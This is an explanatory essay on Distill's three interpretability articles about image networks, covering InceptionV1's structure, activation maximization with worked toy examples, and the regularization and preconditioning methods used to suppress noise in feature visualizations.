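# Distill's Feature Visualization, Building Blocks of Interpretability and Activation Atlas as introductory texts

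## What are the three articles, and what must a reader know to follow them?

"Feature Visualization", "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" and "Activation Atlas" are three illustrated articles about what happens inside a neural network that classifies photographs. The online journal Distill published them between November 2017 and March 2019. Engineers design the structure of such a network, but a training procedure sets the millions of numbers that determine what it computes. The finished network can label photographs accurately even though its builders have little idea how. Interpretability is the field that tries to explain how such networks work, and these articles are among its best-known introductions for image networks.

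### Three articles, three questions

The earliest article, *Feature Visualization* (7 November 2017), is by Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert. It describes how to make pictures that show what a network, or one part of it, responds to. The method starts from random noise and adjusts the image little by little until the chosen part responds strongly. Much of the article explains why a naive version of this method goes wrong and how to fix it.

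A gallery of such pictures doesn't show what the network does with the things it detects. Olah and Arvind Satyanarayan pointed out this gap in a Google blog post announcing the next article, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), which has the same title as the post. The article came out on 6 March 2018, and its seven authors are Olah, Satyanarayan, Ian Johnson, Shan Carter, Schubert, Katherine Ye and Mordvintsev. It combines the pictures from 2017 with estimates of how much each detected thing affected the network's answer. In its running example, a photograph of a Labrador retriever, some neurons respond to floppy ears, and their response raises the score for "Labrador retriever".

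Those displays explain one photograph at a time. Carter, Zan Armstrong, Schubert, Johnson and Olah wanted an overview, so they collected a network's internal responses to a million images and arranged them on a map. They published the work on 6 March 2019 as *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, usually cited as "Activation Atlas". They didn't simply show every neuron because neurons rarely act alone. They compare neurons to the letters of the alphabet, from which a learner can learn much less about English than from its common words. Olah and Schubert also wrote OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing activation atlases*, and thanked their three co-authors at Google.

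The order of publication is a good reading order, but the ideas did not develop strictly in that order. According to the contribution notes in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Mordvintsev had already built interface demonstrations in 2015 that combined feature visualizations with activations and with dimensionality reduction, the technique *Activation Atlas* later used to make its maps.

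### The journal

Distill was a peer-reviewed, web-only machine learning journal. It launched formally in March 2017, after some months of informal operation, and stopped taking submissions in July 2021. Its founders thought that explanations, interactive articles and visualizations suffered because institutions did not treat them as real publications, and they hoped a journal would change that. When the editors announced the hiatus, they wrote that they no longer believed this theory and that the volunteers running the journal were burning out (Distill, 2021).

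Reviewers worked on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and Distill's rules made their reviews public along with the article. This openness matters because some of the authors were also Distill editors. Olah and Carter were the founding editors, according to Y Combinator's launch post, *Distill*, and Satyanarayan joined them in 2018. A substitute editor therefore handled the review of each of the three articles: Ian Goodfellow in 2017, Justin Gilmer in 2018 and Phillip Isola in 2019. Critics still complained that Distill published too many articles by its own editors. The editors replied that few other people wanted to put so much work into explaining things.

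### Where the method came from

The basic idea is eight years older than the 2017 article. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, wanted to know what a unit deep inside a network responds to. One could look through the dataset for the images that excite it most, but then one has to decide how many images to keep and guess what they have in common. So they dropped the requirement that the image be a real one and treated the search as an optimization problem:

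$$x^* = \arg\max_{\|x\|=\rho} h_{ij}(\theta, x)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $\theta$ is the set of network weights, which stay fixed, and $h_{ij}$ is the activation of unit $i$ in layer $j$. The condition $\|x\|=\rho$ fixes the overall size of the pixel values. Without it, scaling up the image could often raise the activation without limit. Erhan and colleagues started from random pixels and repeatedly changed them in the direction that raised the activation fastest. They named this activation maximization, and *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a later survey, credits them with introducing the problem.

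They used tiny images, either handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels or patches of natural scenes of 12 × 12 pixels. For most units, nine different random starts led to roughly the same pattern, which surprised them. With patches of 20 × 20 pixels, different starts no longer led to the same pattern. They suspected that larger images would be harder still, though they thought convolutional networks (explained below) might make the method work.

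In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), engineers at Google, applied this technique to a large convolutional network. They started from noise and gradually changed the image towards what the network would classify as a banana. This worked well only when they also required the image to share some statistics with natural photographs, such as similar neighbouring pixels. The pictures could also reveal mistakes in what the network had learned. Images generated for "dumbbell" showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached, perhaps because the training photographs had never shown a dumbbell without an arm.

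The same post describes the variant that became famous, which starts with an ordinary photograph and amplifies whatever a chosen layer of the network already responds to. If a cloud slightly resembles a bird, each round makes it more birdlike, until a detailed bird appears in the sky. Two weeks later the team released the code, and in *DeepDream* (2015) they invited people to post the results under the tag #deepdream. Artists took it up at once. It was imprecise as a scientific tool because it amplifies everything in a layer together. The 2017 article applies the same method to one detector at a time.

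### InceptionV1

All three articles study the same neural network, which Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) described in *Going deeper with convolutions*. They designed it for that year's ImageNet competition, where it won the classification task. They called it GoogLeNet, but it is also known as InceptionV1, and the articles use both names. The network takes a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels and returns a probability for each of 1,000 classes, such as "snorkel" and "frying pan". It has 22 layers with learned weights, which together contain nearly seven million weights.

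*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses this network because its neurons seem unusually meaningful, though the reason for this was not known when the article was written. Other networks may not give equally legible pictures.

Most of the layers are convolutional. A convolutional layer takes a small window of its input, say 3 × 3 positions, multiplies every number in the window by a learned weight, and adds up the products and a constant. If the total is negative, the layer sets it to zero. The resulting number is called an activation. The layer repeats this calculation with the same weights across the whole image, so one set of weights detects one pattern wherever it appears. This detector is called a channel, and its output is a grid of activations showing where the pattern occurred and how strongly.

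A layer has hundreds of channels, so its output is a block of numbers with three axes, two for position in the image and one for the channel. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* draws this block as a cube, and most of the methods in the three articles are ways of slicing it. The slice for one channel is a map of where that channel's pattern appeared in the image. If you take one position instead, you get an activation vector, which lists everything the layer detected there. Each number in the block belongs to one channel at one position.

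In InceptionV1 the convolutions come in groups that Szegedy and colleagues call Inception modules. Each module looks at its input through windows of three sizes (1 × 1, 3 × 3 and 5 × 5), adds a fourth branch that takes the largest value in each neighbourhood, and stacks the results. There are nine modules. Distill's authors call them mixed3a, mixed3b, mixed4a and so on up to mixed5b, and treat each as one layer. This is why Carter (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, the announcement on Google's research blog, can speak of "about ten layers" where Szegedy and colleagues count 22. Three of the modules give an idea of the sizes:

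| Layer | Positions | Channels | Activations in the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| mixed3b | 28 × 28 | 480 | 376,320 |
| mixed4c | 14 × 14 | 512 | 100,352 |
| mixed5b | 7 × 7 | 1,024 | 50,176 |

Pooling steps between some of the modules shrink the grid by merging neighbouring positions. Each position in a late layer therefore depends on a larger part of the photograph, and the patterns become more elaborate. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), which announced the first article, gives the sequence as edges, textures, patterns, parts and objects.

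In these articles, "neuron" usually means "channel". Strictly, a neuron is one cell of the block, or one channel at one position. "Feature Visualization" (2017) distinguishes the two in its list of things one can optimize, but elsewhere it uses "neuron" for a whole channel. "Activation Atlas" does the same when it describes each neuron as running hundreds of times per image.

### Logits, softmax and the gradient

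After mixed5b the network averages each channel over its 49 positions, which leaves 1,024 numbers. A last layer turns these into 1,000 weighted sums, one per class. These raw scores are the logits. The softmax function converts them into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$. Suppose there were only three classes, with logits 5, 3 and 1. The probabilities would be about 87%, 12% and 2%. Now lower the middle logit from 3 to 1. The top class rises to about 96%, although its own logit has not moved. A logit measures the evidence for one class, whereas a probability depends on all the competitors as well.

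The remaining piece of mathematics is the gradient. Pick any activation $a$ in the network. The input image consists of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, and for each of them one can calculate how fast $a$ would change if that number rose slightly. The list of all these rates is the gradient of $a$ with respect to the pixels, $\nabla_x a$. Computing it takes one pass forward through the network and one pass back. To raise the activation, take a small step along the gradient and repeat:

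$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\nabla_x a(x)$$

with $\eta$ setting the size of the step. Training relies on the same calculus, except that there the images stay fixed and the weights change. Here the weights stay fixed and the image changes.

### Feature visualization and attribution

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert open the 2017 article by separating two lines of research. Feature visualization generates examples to study what a network, or part of it, responds to. Attribution studies which part of a given example was responsible for the network's response.

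Feature visualization uses optimization to produce a new image for a chosen channel, without needing the Labrador photograph. The image, perhaps full of floppy ears, shows what the channel responds to in general. Attribution scores how much each part of this particular photograph contributed to the answer "Labrador retriever"; the ear contributed a lot and the carpet hardly anything. One result can't replace the other, because a channel may respond to floppy ears and still have had no effect on the network's answer for this photograph.

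"Looking for" is a figure of speech that means only that certain inputs give a channel a high activation. The vocabulary was also unsettled in 2017. Feature Visualization warns in a side note that some earlier work had used the term "feature visualization" for attribution, which can confuse anyone who follows the references.

### What is on the page

The articles put much of their argument into figures. *Feature Visualization* often shows optimized images beside real photographs that excite the same channel, so the reader can compare them. Other figures let the reader adjust the optimization settings with sliders, or add two neurons together and see the combined picture. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, hovering over a channel's picture lays a heatmap over the photograph and lists the classes that the channel supports. Clicking traces the channel's connections to earlier and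 later layers. The atlas works more like an online map, and readers can zoom in, switch layers or pick out a class.

The appendix to *Feature Visualization* shows every channel from mixed3a to mixed5b, with a short comment on each layer. It recommends starting with mixed4c, which has detectors for palm trees, wheels and dogs on leashes. It describes the mixed5b pictures as mostly nonsensical collages.

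Olah and colleagues released the code for all three articles as a library named Lucid. The two later articles link their figures to notebooks, pages of code that readers could at the time run in a browser with one click. Distill (2018) reported that more than 6,000 readers had opened notebooks in its articles by August 2018. That was around 3% of the people who had viewed the articles containing them, so nearly all readers had to learn from the text and figures.

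### Tutorials or research?

Distill published both new results, which its rules called "Research", and "Exposition", which included reviews, tutorials and primers. None of the three articles calls itself a tutorial.

"Activation Atlas" is the most clearly a research paper, since it introduces a new technique and refers to itself as "our paper". "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" proposes new interfaces, which it calls speculative, and a scheme for inventing more of them. "Feature Visualization", from 2017, comes closest to a tutorial, since a good part of it surveys other people's methods and sorts them into families. But it also claims new results, and its contribution notes list "Research Contributions" separately from writing and exposition. It describes the work on preconditioning, a way of changing the coordinates in which the image is optimized, as probably the biggest technical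 advance.

Teachers have still used the material as an introduction. *Learned Features*, a chapter in Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, uses pictures from the 2017 appendix to show what the layers of a convolutional network learn. But the articles require more background than a textbook would. The 2017 article uses layers, channels and softmax from the start with little explanation. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, published four months later, introduces the cube of activations, and the plainest description of InceptionV1 comes only in *Activation Atlas*. A beginner who gets stuck on the first article may do well to read the openings of the other two and then go back.

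## How do you make an image that shows what a neuron looks for?

*Feature Visualization* opens with four snapshots of one image, at steps 0, 4, 48 and 2,048. The first is random noise, and the last strongly activates unit 11 of the layer mixed4a. A program gets from each snapshot to the next by repeating the small step along the gradient described earlier. You can do this by hand if the neuron is small enough.

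### Three steps on a toy neuron

Imagine a photograph of three pixels in a row, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and a neuron that computes

$$a = \max(0,\; -x_1 + 2x_2 - x_3)$$

Start from random values, say 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3. The activation is −0.4 + 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.3. As long as the total is positive, brightening the first or third pixel a little lowers the activation by the same amount, and brightening the middle one raises it by twice as much. The gradient is therefore (−1, 2, −1). With a step size of 0.1, each step adds (−0.1, 0.2, −0.1) to the image:

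| Step | Pixels | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.3, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.2, 0.9, 0.1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.1, 1.0, 0.0 | 1.9 |

The third step would have raised the middle pixel to 1.1, which is brighter than white, so it stops at 1. One more step makes the pixels black, white, black and raises the activation to 2, the highest this neuron can reach. The picture is a thin bright line on a dark background, and someone who had never seen the weights could tell from it what the neuron detects.

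This method fails from some starting points. If the pixels start at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6, the total is −0.3, so the neuron outputs zero. Small changes to the pixels leave the output at zero, so the gradient is also zero and the image never changes. Maximizing the total before the cut-off at zero is applied avoids this problem. In his 2018 seminar slides on the article, also titled *Feature Visualization*, Johannes Vogt recommends the same change for the opposite task of finding an image that drives a neuron as far below zero as possible.

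In a real network the gradient changes as the image changes, so the program must recompute it at every step. The program also climbs only to a nearby peak, which may not be the highest one. In practice people stop after a fixed number of steps, which was 2,560 for most images in the 2017 article.

The image with the highest activation is not always the clearest. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applies the method to a model of the brain's responses. Across several runs for an area that responds to faces, the run with the clearest face did not have the highest activation. The paper recommends choosing a representative picture by eye from several runs, which makes the result easier to read but also favours pictures that match what the researcher already expected.

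### What to maximize

The same procedure works for any number computed from the network's activations. *Feature Visualization* lists five choices. Below, $a_n[x,y,c]$ is the activation of channel $c$ at position $(x,y)$ in layer $n$, the grid has $w \times h$ positions, and $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$.

| Objective | Quantity to maximize | What the picture tells the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | $a_n[x,y,c]$ | What one detector responds to at one place |
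| Channel | $\frac{1}{wh}\sum_{x,y} a_n[x,y,c]$ | What that detector responds to anywhere in the image |
| Layer (DeepDream) | $\sum_{x,y,c} a_n[x,y,c]^2$ | What kinds of pattern the layer as a whole handles |
| Class logit | $z_k$ | What the network counts as evidence for the class |
| Class probability | $e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$ | What makes the class more likely than its rivals |

The article gives the channel objective only as a whole slice of the activation block. Vogt's slides average the slice to get one number, as in the table, while Molnar's *Learned Features* sums it. The same image maximizes both, because the sum and the average differ only by a constant factor.

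Most pictures in the article use the channel objective, which rewards the pattern at every position, so the pattern repeats across the image. This does little harm in an early layer, where each neuron responds to only a small patch and the picture is a tiling of small textures. By mixed4c, the patterns are complicated enough that the neuron objective often helps more, according to the *Feature Visualization* appendix. For example, a single dog on a leash is easier to recognize than a dozen overlapping ones.

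DeepDream tends to exaggerate whatever is already in the image because the layer objective squares each activation. The gradient of $a^2$ is $2a$ times the gradient of $a$, so a channel with activation 10 contributes ten times as much to the change in the image as an equally sensitive channel with activation 1. Each step strengthens the strongest responses, which then have even more influence on the next step. The choice of layer determines the level of detail. Mordvintsev and colleagues got strokes and simple ornaments from lower layers and whole objects from higher ones.

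Researchers have since added other objectives. *Probing the Probes* (2025) studies concept vectors, which are directions in a layer's activation space meant to represent a concept such as "boat" or "horse". Its objective is higher when an image produces activations that point in the chosen direction, and the rest of the method comes from the 2017 article.

### Logits or probabilities?

To see what the network takes a class to look like, it might seem natural to maximize the class's probability, since that is the network's final answer. But as the earlier softmax example showed, a probability also rises when only the rivals' logits fall. With logits 2, 1 and 0, the first class has a probability of

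$$\frac{e^2}{e^2+e^1+e^0} \approx 0.67$$

Lowering the other two logits by 1 raises the first class's probability to 0.84. Raising only the first logit, from 2 to 3, gives the same result, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Maximizing the probability therefore doesn't favor an image with more of the class in it over an image with less of the other classes.

The derivatives show how strong the second incentive is:

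$$\frac{\partial p_k}{\partial z_k} = p_k(1-p_k), \qquad \frac{\partial p_k}{\partial z_j} = -p_k\,p_j \quad (j \neq k)$$

If three classes have logits of 2, 1 and 0, the first class's softmax probability changes at a rate of about 0.22 with its own logit, and −0.16 and −0.06 with the other two. The negative rates always add up to the same size as the positive one. In InceptionV1, each class has 999 alternatives, and *Feature Visualization* warns that making them unlikely is often the easiest way to raise a class's probability.

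The warning against maximizing a class's probability goes back to *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), in which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman made the first such pictures for networks trained on ImageNet. They started from a blank image instead of noise and maximized the class's logit, minus a penalty on large pixel values. When they tried maximizing the probability instead, the results were "not visually prominent". They took this as support for their explanation that the probability can be raised by lowering the logits of other classes.

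Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert also got better-looking images from logits, but they mention a rival explanation, which is that softmax may simply be hard to optimize through. They don't say why it would be. One possible reason is visible in the derivatives, which all contain the factor $p_k$. If the class starts with a probability of one in a million, the gradient is almost zero. A standard remedy is to maximize the logarithm of the probability,

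$$\log p_k = z_k - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

whose last term is called the LogSumExp of the logits. The best image stays the same, but the tiny factor disappears from the gradient. In the authors' experience this was no better than using the raw probability.

That result is only weak evidence against the rival explanation. The gradient of $\log p_k$ is the gradient of $p_k$ divided by $p_k$, so at any image the two point in the same direction and differ only in length. The article generally used Adam, an optimizer that adjusts its steps for the size of recent gradients, which cancels much of the difference in length. If it used Adam here too, the logarithm could hardly have helped, whichever explanation is right. The article gives no measurements, and the disappointing pictures of 2013 fit both explanations equally well.

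Logits also have a weakness, because an image that maximizes the logit for "hartebeest", an African antelope, will probably raise the logit for "impala" too, and the impala logit may even end up higher. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* therefore argues for maximizing the probability or its logarithm to find what is unique to a class. *Feature Visualization* also accepts probabilities as a principled objective, provided that a model of realistic images constrains the optimizer. Without such a model, logits are the better choice for a beginner, though the picture may contain features that several classes share.

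### Why not look through real photographs?

Erhan and colleagues had already considered searching a collection of photographs for those that activate a channel most. *Feature Visualization* gives two reasons for optimizing an image instead. Optimization separates the causes of a response from things that merely accompany them, and it is more flexible.

We can illustrate the claim about causes by adding a fourth pixel that the toy neuron ignores. If this pixel happens to be as bright as the middle one in every photograph in the collection, the photographs with the highest activation will all have two bright pixels, and nobody could tell from them which one matters. In gradient ascent, changing the fourth pixel doesn't affect the activation, so it keeps its random starting value while the other three form a line.

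The article makes this point with a figure about four channels of mixed4a. For each channel, the figure shows a set of photographs, an optimized image and a question as a caption. The caption for unit 6 is "Baseball—or stripes?", and the others contrast animal faces with snouts, clouds with fluffiness, and buildings with sky. The figure works because readers who look at the photographs first will probably settle on the wrong answer, then see their mistake when they look at the optimized image.

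The figure is weaker as evidence. Feature Visualization shows four channels selected from more than 5,000 and doesn't say how often photographs mislead. "Stripes" is also a person's interpretation of a strange picture. One could check that interpretation by showing unit 6 striped things that aren't baseballs, but the article reports no such test.

A later Distill article, *Curve Detectors*, does run this kind of check. Optimizing an image for one channel of mixed3b produces curves, but many of the photographs that most strongly activate the channel show clocks, which could suggest that it detects clocks. Nick Cammarata and his co-authors then drew plain curves by computer. Some of them activated the channel up to 24 standard deviations above its average for the dataset, so the optimized image had correctly indicated that the channel responds to curves.

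*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) states the causal argument most strongly: everything in the finished image is there because it made the neuron fire more. That claim needs three qualifications.

- The causes are causes of the activation in this particular network. The arms on the dumbbells of 2015 appeared because they raised the dumbbell score, so optimization correctly showed a correlation that the network itself had learned.
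- Some of what raises the activation is noise that no photograph contains. Vogt started from a photograph that suited the snout channel and optimized it without any constraint. The snout stayed as it was, and fine-grained patterns spread over the rest of the picture.
- The constraints that suppress this noise also shape the image. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) warns that hand-made constraints can bring in biases from outside the network.

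In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) found that these images had no substantial advantage over photographs in helping people understand what causes a neuron to activate.

Feature Visualization's argument that optimization is more flexible is easier to accept. Optimization can show how a given image would have to change for a second neuron to respond as well, while a fixed collection may contain no such image. It also works without the training photographs, which are not always available. The article's other example, watching a feature develop during training, is less convincing, because one could also repeat the search through the photographs at each stage.

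*A Distributional View* adds that optimization needs less computing than searching a dataset, which is true for up to a few hundred channels. Making an image in 2,560 steps takes about 5,000 passes through the network, counting both forward and backward, whereas searching ImageNet's 1.2 million training photographs takes 1.2 million. But one search covers every channel, while optimization must be repeated for each.

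### What photographs do better

Optimization usually gives one image, for a neuron's highest activation, or two if one also optimizes for the lowest. Photographs can show what produces the whole range in between. For unit 492, the "buildings or sky" channel, *Feature Visualization* shows photographs with the lowest, slightly negative, slightly positive and highest activations, beside a negative and a positive optimized image. Photographs can also reveal that a neuron responds to a second, unrelated kind of thing, which a single optimized image can easily miss. Olah and colleagues therefore use both, and *Curve Detectors* argues that nothing can replace looking at a neuron's responses to real images.

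Recent results suggest that much of the ambiguity comes from looking only at the top photographs. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) studied features inside two newer image networks. They gave a language model evidence about a feature and asked it which of two new photographs would activate the feature more, so guessing would score 50%. On bird photographs, using features from a network named DINOv3, the language model answered correctly 66.3% of the time when it saw only the top photographs. Adding photographs with low activation raised this to 73.0%, while adding generated images that showed the effect of turning the feature up and down raised it only to 68.2%. All three kinds of evidence together gave 74.8%.

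Those generated images start from a real photograph and alter one feature, so they are not feature visualizations in the 2017 sense. They serve the same purpose, though, and sometimes clarified what a feature represented when photographs could not. One feature seemed to represent pale tail feathers, but the photographs were also consistent with the tail's pose or a bird in flight. When Gu and colleagues turned the feature up, the tail became whiter.

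## Why does plain optimization give noise, and how do the remedies work?

Gradient ascent on the raw pixels of an image can make a channel of InceptionV1 respond very strongly, but the picture usually looks like static. *Feature Visualization* shows this failure before explaining it, opening the section "The Enemy of Feature Visualization" with an enlarged image full of fine, nonsensical patterns. It warns in the caption that careful tuning of the step size won't remove them. If the optimization runs long enough, something of what the channel detects tends to appear, but the noise still dominates.

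Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert call these patterns "high-frequency", a term from Fourier analysis, which describes an image as a sum of waves of light and dark. A wave of frequency 1 goes from dark to light and back once across the image, and a wave of frequency 100 does so a hundred times. In photographs, the low-frequency waves are strong and form the large shapes, while the high-frequency waves are weaker and add edges and texture. In the noisy images, the high-frequency waves are far too strong.

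### Why fine patterns raise the activation

The noise is closely related to adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that a person doesn't notice, even though the network gives a wrong answer. Gradient ascent can also make an adversarial example by starting from a photograph and raising the score of a wrong class.

Tiny changes can be enough because the network has so many inputs. Suppose changing any one of InceptionV1's 150,528 input numbers by a single brightness level out of 255, in the right direction, raises a class's logit by only 0.0001. If the effects add up, changing all of them raises the logit by about 15. That makes the odds of this class over any class with an unchanged logit more than three million times higher. The right direction may be brighter for one pixel and darker for the next, so the combined change looks like noise.

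Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) add in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* that the gradient often has large high-frequency components, so following it leads away from natural images. Networks trained to resist adversarial examples show the noise patterns less often, as Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) note in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*. This is another sign that the patterns are related to adversarial examples.

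Part of the noise comes from the network's strided convolutions, which move their window by more than one pixel at a time. For example, a window three pixels wide that moves along a row in steps of two covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. Pixels 3 and 5 belong to two windows, while pixels 4 and 6 belong to one. If every window passes back the same gradient to each of its pixels, pixels 3 and 5 receive twice as much as their neighbours. In two dimensions, the relative amounts are 4, 2 and 1, which form a checkerboard that gradient ascent adds to the image at every step.

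Pooling has a similar effect. A max-pooling step keeps only the largest value in each window, so backpropagation sends the whole gradient to that value's position. *Feature Visualization* shows the resulting checkerboard patterns in a figure. It describes this effect as an important part of the explanation, but says that why the patterns form is not fully understood.

### From no constraint to real photographs

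Every remedy restricts or discourages some of the images that the optimizer could produce. A figure in *Feature Visualization* arranges ten earlier papers by how strongly they do this. With no constraint, the result is an adversarial example. At the other extreme, only real photographs are allowed, which brings back the "baseball or stripes" problem. Stronger constraints give more realistic images, which tell more about how the network behaves in real use but may mislead through correlations of this kind. The figure helps beginners because it places a long list of tricks on a single scale.

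Between the two ends lie three families of methods: frequency penalties, transformation robustness and learned priors.

### Frequency penalties

The most direct approach is to penalize fine detail. Total variation measures how much neighbouring pixels differ. One common form is

$$R(x) = \sum_{i,j} (x_{i+1,j} - x_{i,j})^2 + (x_{i,j+1} - x_{i,j})^2$$

and the program then maximizes $a(x) - \lambda R(x)$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

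The three-pixel neuron from the previous section shows the drawback of this penalty. Without it, the neuron's best image was black, white, black, with an activation of 2. If the middle pixel is brighter than both neighbours by $d$, the activation is $2d$ and the penalty is $2\lambda d^2$. With $\lambda = 1$, activation minus penalty is largest at $d = 0.5$, so the line has half its former contrast and the activation falls to 1. This neuron detects a thin bright line, so the penalty has weakened the feature the picture should show.

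Blurring the image after each step works in much the same way. Suppose each step's gradient adds one unit of strength to both a slow wave and a fast wave, and the blur then multiplies the slow wave's strength by 0.99 and the fast wave's by 0.5. The slow wave levels off at 99 units and the fast wave at 1. Feature Visualization describes blurring as equivalent to a penalty on each wave's squared strength, with a weight that depends on the wave's frequency.

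Both methods weaken real edges along with the noise. A bilateral filter preserves edges a little better because it averages each pixel mainly with neighbours of similar colour. This smooths speckle within a surface and leaves the border between two surfaces fairly sharp.

### Transformation robustness

Another approach is to demand that the image still works after someone has moved it slightly. Before each step the program shifts, rotates or rescales the image at random, and then computes the gradient for the altered version. Over many steps it maximizes the average

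$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\,[\,a(\tau(x))\,]$$

where $\tau$ stands for a random transformation.

Shifting the image by one pixel, known as jitter, helps suppress noise. If the image has alternating light and dark stripes one pixel wide, the shift puts the light stripes where the dark ones were. Stripes that raised the activation before the shift may well lower it afterwards, so over many steps the gradient updates to them largely cancel. The same shift barely changes a pattern of stripes fifty pixels wide. Jitter also moves the image relative to the windows of the strided layers, so the checkerboard in the gradient keeps landing on different pixels.

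According to *Feature Visualization*, even small transformations are very effective, especially together with a frequency penalty. They also weaken the response. Fel and colleagues tested the 2017 method on FlexiViT, a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and relates them to each other. The images reached an average logit of 12.4 without transformations and 3.22 with them. Transformations did bring the images closer to real photographs, lowering the FID, a measure of the distance between two sets of images inside another network, from 312.5 to 259.0. But large rotations would spoil the picture of a channel that responds only to lines at one angle.

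### Learned priors

Penalties and jitter are crude descriptions of what photographs look like. One can instead train a second network on real photographs and use it to keep the image realistic. A generator $G$, for example, turns a short list of numbers $v$ into a lifelike image. The program changes $v$ to maximize $a(G(v))$, so it tries only images that the generator can make.

The second network may also estimate how probable an image is. The program can then add the gradient of $\log p(x)$ to the gradient of the objective. If the objective is the log probability of class $k$, Bayes' rule gives

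$$\log p(k \mid x) + \log p(x) = \log p(x \mid k) + \text{constant}$$

so the program is now searching for a probable image of that class. This is why the 2017 article accepts probabilities as an objective here. A simpler method by Wei and colleagues compares each patch of the image with the most similar patches from the training photographs and penalizes the difference.

Learned priors give the most photorealistic pictures, but they make it unclear where the content came from. If a channel detects only floppy ears, a generator that has learned that ears come attached to dogs may draw a whole dog, and the reader can't tell from the picture which parts raised the activation. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* avoids learned priors because a generator that had learned to draw faces might be the only source of a face in its picture for the brain's face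 area.

### Preconditioning

Before 2017, some researchers had smoothed the gradient rather than the image. It was unclear whether this counted as a frequency penalty, since a fine pattern can still form if the gradient consistently points toward it. *Feature Visualization* explains smoothing the gradient as preconditioning, which means doing the same optimization in different coordinates.

Coordinates matter because gradient ascent depends on the units in which the program stores its numbers. Let $b_f$ be the strength of the wave of frequency $f$ in the image, and let the program store $u_f$, with

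$$b_f = \frac{u_f}{f}$$

If $g_f$ is the gradient of the activation with respect to $b_f$, the chain rule makes the gradient with respect to $u_f$ equal to $g_f / f$. A plain step therefore changes $u_f$ by $\eta g_f / f$. To get the change in the image, divide by $f$ again:

$$\Delta b_f = \eta\,\frac{g_f}{f^2}$$

If the image-space gradients are equal, frequency 10 moves a hundred times less than frequency 1.

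Adam changes this ratio because it adjusts each step for the size of recent gradients, so $u_1$ and $u_{10}$ move by about the same amount. Converting $u_f$ to $b_f$ still multiplies by $1/f$, so frequency 10 moves about a tenth as much as frequency 1. The article generally used Adam, so a ratio of ten is the better estimate for its pictures.

The factor $1/f$ is a natural choice because the strength of the waves in photographs is roughly proportional to it. After scaling, the stored numbers for slow and fast waves have similar sizes in a typical photograph. The Fourier transform also makes these numbers uncorrelated, as long as the correlation between a pixel and its neighbour is the same everywhere in the image. Statisticians call data with both properties whitened.

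The noise reduction comes from scaling the frequencies. The Fourier transform alone doesn't change a plain gradient step, because it only rotates the coordinates and leaves the steepest direction the same. Zhu and Cangelosi write that optimizing in the Fourier domain inherently suppresses high-frequency artifacts, but the algorithm they print doesn't scale the frequencies. If their code follows it, the cleaner pictures must have another source, such as the random jitter, resizing and rotation that the algorithm also includes.

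Colours need separate treatment because the red, green and blue values of a pixel tend to rise and fall together, and the Fourier transform doesn't remove this correlation. Feature Visualization measures the correlation in the training photographs and uses a Cholesky decomposition to write the colour covariance matrix $\Sigma$ as $LL^{\top}$. The program stores uncorrelated colours $u$ and converts them to visible colours $Lu$. A plain gradient step on $u$ then changes the visible colours by $\eta\,\Sigma g$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $g$ is the gradient with respect to the visible colours.

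Suppose an image has only red and green channels, each with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. A gradient of +1 in both channels then gives a step proportional to 1.9 in each. A gradient of +1 in red and −1 in green gives a step proportional to only +0.1 in red and −0.1 in green. The program can therefore change brightness 19 times faster than the contrast between the two colours, which makes coloured speckle less likely.

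A figure in the article compares the directions of steepest ascent under different measures of distance. The decorrelated direction contains fewer high frequencies than the ordinary gradient, while the direction found when distance is measured by the largest change to any single pixel contains more. Adam's first step in pixel coordinates is close to this last direction, since it moves nearly every pixel by the same amount, up or down.

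### A faster search or a different result?

Preconditioning changes the coordinates the program optimizes in, but it does not move the peaks of the activation. Every method would eventually reach the same peak if there were only one, but there are many, so the coordinates can affect which one the program climbs.

Feature Visualization leaves open whether its preconditioner only speeds up the search or also acts as a regularizer. Ordinary gradient descent kept improving as the number of steps grew exponentially, so it might eventually reach the same picture. But with every other regularizer switched off, the preconditioner still seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns. According to the article, comparing the methods fairly is also hard because each needs its own settings.

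Both observations can be true. If a program stops after 2,560 steps, frequencies that change slowly don't have time to develop fully, so slowing down the high frequencies works as a regularizer even if they would catch up later. Fel and colleagues later reported that high frequencies eventually come through when one applies the 2017 method to very deep networks, which fits this explanation.

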